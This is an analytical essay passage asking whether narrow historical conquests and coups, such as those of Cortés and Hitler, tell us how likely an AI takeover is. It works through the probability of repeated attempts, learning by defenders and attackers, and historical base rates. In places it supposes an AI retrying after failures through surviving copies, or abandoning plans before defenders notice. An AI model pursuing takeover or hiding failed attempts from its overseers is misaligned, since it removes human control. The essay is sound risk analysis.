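Kokotajlo thinks that practice helped the conquistadors to win, whereas no AI would have practised taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this lack of experience. That is plausible, but the conquistadors don't support it, because if they won through experience, their success is little evidence of what intelligence can do without it. He also argues that if they had no advantage in cunning or experience, the case for worrying about AI is stronger, since technology a little better than their opponents' would have been enough to win.

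An AI takeover would also have a different target. Cortés took an empire and coup leaders take a state, but nobody has conquered the whole world. An AI that controlled one country would still face the others. Forethought argues that rapid AI progress might give the leading country such a large advantage that a coup there would amount to control of the rest. Whether this is right depends on how far ahead that country would be, which we can't learn from studying the fall of Tenochtitlan.

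### Repeated attempts

A low chance of success is less reassuring if there will be many attempts. If each of twenty independent attempts has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 percent. At 1 percent each, it would take 69 attempts for the total to reach one half. So a critic could be right that any given takeover would probably fail, and takeover could still be likely over a decade with many capable systems.

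After an attempt to seize power fails, the same people may try again or others may take their place. Hitler became chancellor ten years after his failed putsch, and Spaniards kept returning to Yucatán after the Maya had driven them out. An AI might find it easier than a person to try again, because copies of it could survive a failure that would have left a human plotter dead or in prison.

But the total of 64 percent depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the 5 percent figure reflects doubt about the defences, with an even chance that they are perfect and an even chance that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Twenty attempts would then give a total of 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 44 percent. Even a thousand attempts could not raise the total above 50 percent, because all of them would fail if the defences were perfect.

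Defenders can also learn. If every failure led them to halve the next attempt's chance of success, from 5 percent to 2.5 and so on, the total chance of success would never exceed 10 percent, however many attempts followed. Attackers learn too, as Pizarro probably did from Cortés. Which side learns more from each failure matters more than the chance at the first attempt, and past near-failures are little help in judging which side that would be. It is more useful to know whether defenders would notice failed attempts at all. If an AI abandoned a plan before anyone saw it, defenders would learn nothing and the AI would be no worse off.

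### Possible, common or easy

The claims that takeover from a weak position is possible, that it is common and that it is easy each need different evidence, but people on both sides of the debate tend to confuse them.

Near-failure does not refute the claim that a weak party can seize power. If Cortés started weak and won, then somebody in his position could win, whether his chance was 5 percent or 50. A stronger objection is that these men were not weak when it mattered. Indigenous allies made up more than 99 percent of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan, Hitler led the largest party in Germany, and Castillo Armas had the backing of the United States. Kokotajlo can answer that weak parties win by attracting stronger allies, and that an AI could do the same. This disagreement does not depend on how narrow the victories were.

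Showing that takeover attempts often succeed requires counting the failures. Estimating how likely one famous winner was to succeed cannot replace that count, although careful estimates for a representative sample of attempts would help. Launched coups have already been counted, and about half succeeded, but most of the plotters already held positions in the army or the state.

Evidence of near-failure can count most strongly against the claim that takeover is easy. If a careful judge would have given Cortés a 30 percent chance of success when he marched inland, his conquest was not easy, even though 30 percent is surprisingly high for about 300 men against an empire. The estimate has to be for the start of the campaign, not for his worst moment.

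None of this gives a probability of AI takeover. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* warns that stories are a poor way to predict the future because most of them are too specific to be probable. Historical rates are the usual alternative, but with AI it is unclear which rates to use. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several for artificial general intelligence that surpasses humans, including what happened to other species when a more capable one appeared, how much governments and companies control compared with individuals, and how often major inventions transformed the world. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that such an AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Adding conquests and coups to his list would give another rough figure, but no way to decide how much weight to put on it.

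Suppose a judge estimates an AI's chance of succeeding, if it tried to take over, by giving historical seizures of power 30 percent of the weight and everything else 70 percent. Lowering the historical success rate from 45 to 26 percent, as in the earlier calculation, would lower the final estimate by about 6 percentage points. That matters, but learning more about the AI's abilities or the defences around it might change the estimate much more. Cortés's escapes have no bearing on whether an AI would try at all.

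History can also be useful without supplying a rate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe about relying on a single case and on a biased historical record. But it also describes how writers use the past to find mistakes to avoid. One example is the security breaches at the Manhattan Project, which are a reason not to put off safety work in the belief that a project can keep its secrets. Similarly, the Guatemalan officers at Zacapa are a reason to ask who would obey an AI-backed usurper out of fear, whatever the coup's odds of success were in June 1954.

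The difference between a 10 percent and a 30 percent historical chance of losing control of a country may not matter much to someone deciding whether to build defences, since either would be alarming. A chance of one in ten thousand would matter a great deal, but no analysis of a few famous near-failures could establish a figure that low.
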